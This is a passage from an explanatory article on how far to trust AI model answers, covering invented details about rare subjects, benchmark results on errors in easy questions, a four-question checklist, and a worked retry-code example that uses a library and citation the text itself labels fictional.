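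The questions may also be easy to answer without knowing the subject. Each one states that something was impossible or unnecessary, so a model can answer with a typical reason. Someone who has never heard of An Chang-ok might guess that An isn't a South Korean citizen, which is another accepted answer. A third accepted answer, that Choi didn't win office in a public election, requires no knowledge of An.

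Toroghi and colleagues also split the answers judged correct into single claims and checked them against Wikidata and Wikipedia. These answers often contained unsupported claims, more so for rare subjects. Some claims may be true but missing from both sources, which cover obscure subjects less fully. Still, the results fit the idea that a model can apply familiar reasoning to an unfamiliar person and invent the personal details it needs.

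### Mistakes on easy questions

Models don't always answer correctly, even when the method is common and the subject is familiar. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right on each of four attempts, so it needs 16 right answers out of 16.

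The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, and each solved every question at least once in four attempts. But they passed only 85.8% of the families on average, so they didn't solve the questions reliably.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The real figure is higher, so the mistakes must cluster on certain questions. The model therefore answers most easy questions correctly more than 97% of the time, and a few much less often.

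These rates would be too pessimistic for a random set of easy questions, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Errors in visual perception also account for 73% of the wrong answers. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that mistakes about position, direction or path made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures. So the current risk for written methods looks like an occasional slip, which a test can catch.

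### Four questions for each part of an answer

A sentence can combine a sound method with an invented detail, so it makes sense to judge each separately. These four questions follow from the evidence on methods and recall, although nobody has tested them as a procedure.

1. Can a reader derive it? A reader can work out a binary conversion from a rule, but not a birthday. Models are usually more reliable when a general rule gives the answer, and the reader can check the result with the same rule.

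2. Would many variants be acceptable? A programmer can write a loop in dozens of ways, but a parameter has one correct name. A plausible guess is often good enough when many variants work, and it is usually wrong when only one does.

3. How common is this exact detail, as opposed to its topic? Many pages discuss a famous composer, but perhaps none of them names the composer's landlord. A useful test is whether many unrelated pages would have a reason to state this exact thing. Readers often can't tell, especially outside their own field, and should then assume that the detail is rare.

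4. Can someone run it or look it up? The answer doesn't show whether the part is wrong, but it decides which check to use. Running suits methods, preferably on a small case with a known result. Looking up suits details, preferably in the original source. If neither is possible, the reader can leave the detail out or mark it as unconfirmed.

The riskiest parts are those that nobody can derive, that have only one correct form and that few pages state.

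### A worked example

Suppose a programmer needs to download pages from an unreliable server and asks a model for code that retries failed requests with growing delays. The programmer wants the code to use a little-known library called calmfetch and asks the model to cite a supporting paper. The library and the paper are both fictional.

```python
import random, time
import calmfetch

def fetch(url):
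    # Random delays reduce collisions (Lind and Rao, 2017, pp. 212-219)
    for attempt in range(5):
        reply = calmfetch.get(url, deadline=10)
        if reply.status not in (429, 503):
            return reply
        time.sleep(random.uniform(0, 2 ** attempt))
    raise RuntimeError("gave up after 5 attempts")
```

The code makes up to five requests. After each failure it waits for a random time, up to 1 second at first, then up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. The delays grow to give the server time to recover, and they are random so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment. A server sends the code 429 when it has received too many requests and 503 when it is temporarily unavailable.

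| Part | Can a reader derive it? | Acceptable variants | How common is the exact detail? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with growing delays | Yes | Many | Very common | Run it against a fake server |
| Codes 429 and 503 | No | Few | Very common | Glance at a list of codes |
| `calmfetch` | No | One | Rare | Find it in the package registry |
| `get`, `deadline` and `status` | No | One each | Rare | Read the documentation for the installed version |
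| Authors, year and pages | No | One | Rare | Search a catalogue of papers |
| Random delays reduce collisions | Yes | Several papers could support it | Common, but perhaps not in this paper | Read the paper |

The two status codes show why the third question is necessary. They are as arbitrary as a birthday, but so many web pages and programs use them that a model is very unlikely to get them wrong.

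To test the loop, the programmer can set up a fake server that fails twice and then works. The program should make exactly three requests. If the fake server always fails, the test reveals a small bug, because the program waits up to 16 seconds after the fifth failure before giving up. The loop is the safest kind of content by the first three questions, and it still contains a mistake, though running the code finds it quickly.

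Running the code is a weaker check for the parameter `deadline`. Python usually reports an error if a parameter doesn't exist, but some functions accept any name and ignore the ones they don't use. If calmfetch did this and the real parameter were `timeout`, the program would seem fine until a server failed to reply, and then it might wait forever. The name could also be right but the number wrong, since some libraries use seconds and others milliseconds. The documentation would confirm both the name and the unit.

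Attackers sometimes register package names that models invent, so a programmer who finds the package by name should also check that it is the intended project, for example by following the link from the project's own website.

The programmer has to check that the cited paper exists, that its details are right and that it supports the claim. A catalogue search is enough for the first two, but the programmer has to read the paper to check the third. Asking the model whether the paper is real isn't a good check, and comparing two separate answers misses any mistake that the model repeats. If the paper doesn't exist, the claim about random delays may still be true, and the programmer can look for another source or delete the comment.

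### When the questions mislead

A well-known method can have an exception that few texts mention. Suppose the programmer reuses the loop to send payments. A server might take a customer's money and then fail before it confirms the payment. The program would then try again, and the customer would pay twice. The loop would still seem safe on all four questions, because it is common, easy to derive and open to many variants, and it passes the test with a fake server that handles no money.

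Programmers usually avoid this problem by sending a unique key with each payment, so that the server recognises a repeated request. A model may well have learned this, but far more training texts discuss retrying requests than explain when retrying is dangerous, so the exception has much less support than the method.

The slope formula, (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁), has a simpler exception. It doesn't work for vertical lines, because x₂ − x₁ is zero. Ruis and colleagues reproduce two influential documents about slopes. One is a program with a separate branch for vertical lines, and the other is an exam question that gives the formula without mentioning them. A model could learn the formula from either document but the exception only from the program. Testing it on two points with different x-values wouldn't show whether it had learned the exception.

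It helps to ask when a method fails and to test it on unusual inputs, such as zero, an empty list or the same request sent twice. One can also ask the model when the method fails, since models can often recognise a fact they didn't produce unprompted. For payments, the payment service's documentation is a better source than the model.

The third question can also mislead when the most common version of a detail is out of date, as with functions that a library has removed. Running the code with the installed version of the library usually reveals the problem, but a familiar fact, such as who runs a company, has to be checked against a recent source.

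The questions will also flag many details that are correct, because the strongest models now recall most of the hard facts on tests such as AA-Omniscience. This hardly matters for code, since looking up a parameter takes seconds. But checking 200 citations in a document could take days, so it makes sense to start with those that would do the most harm if wrong.
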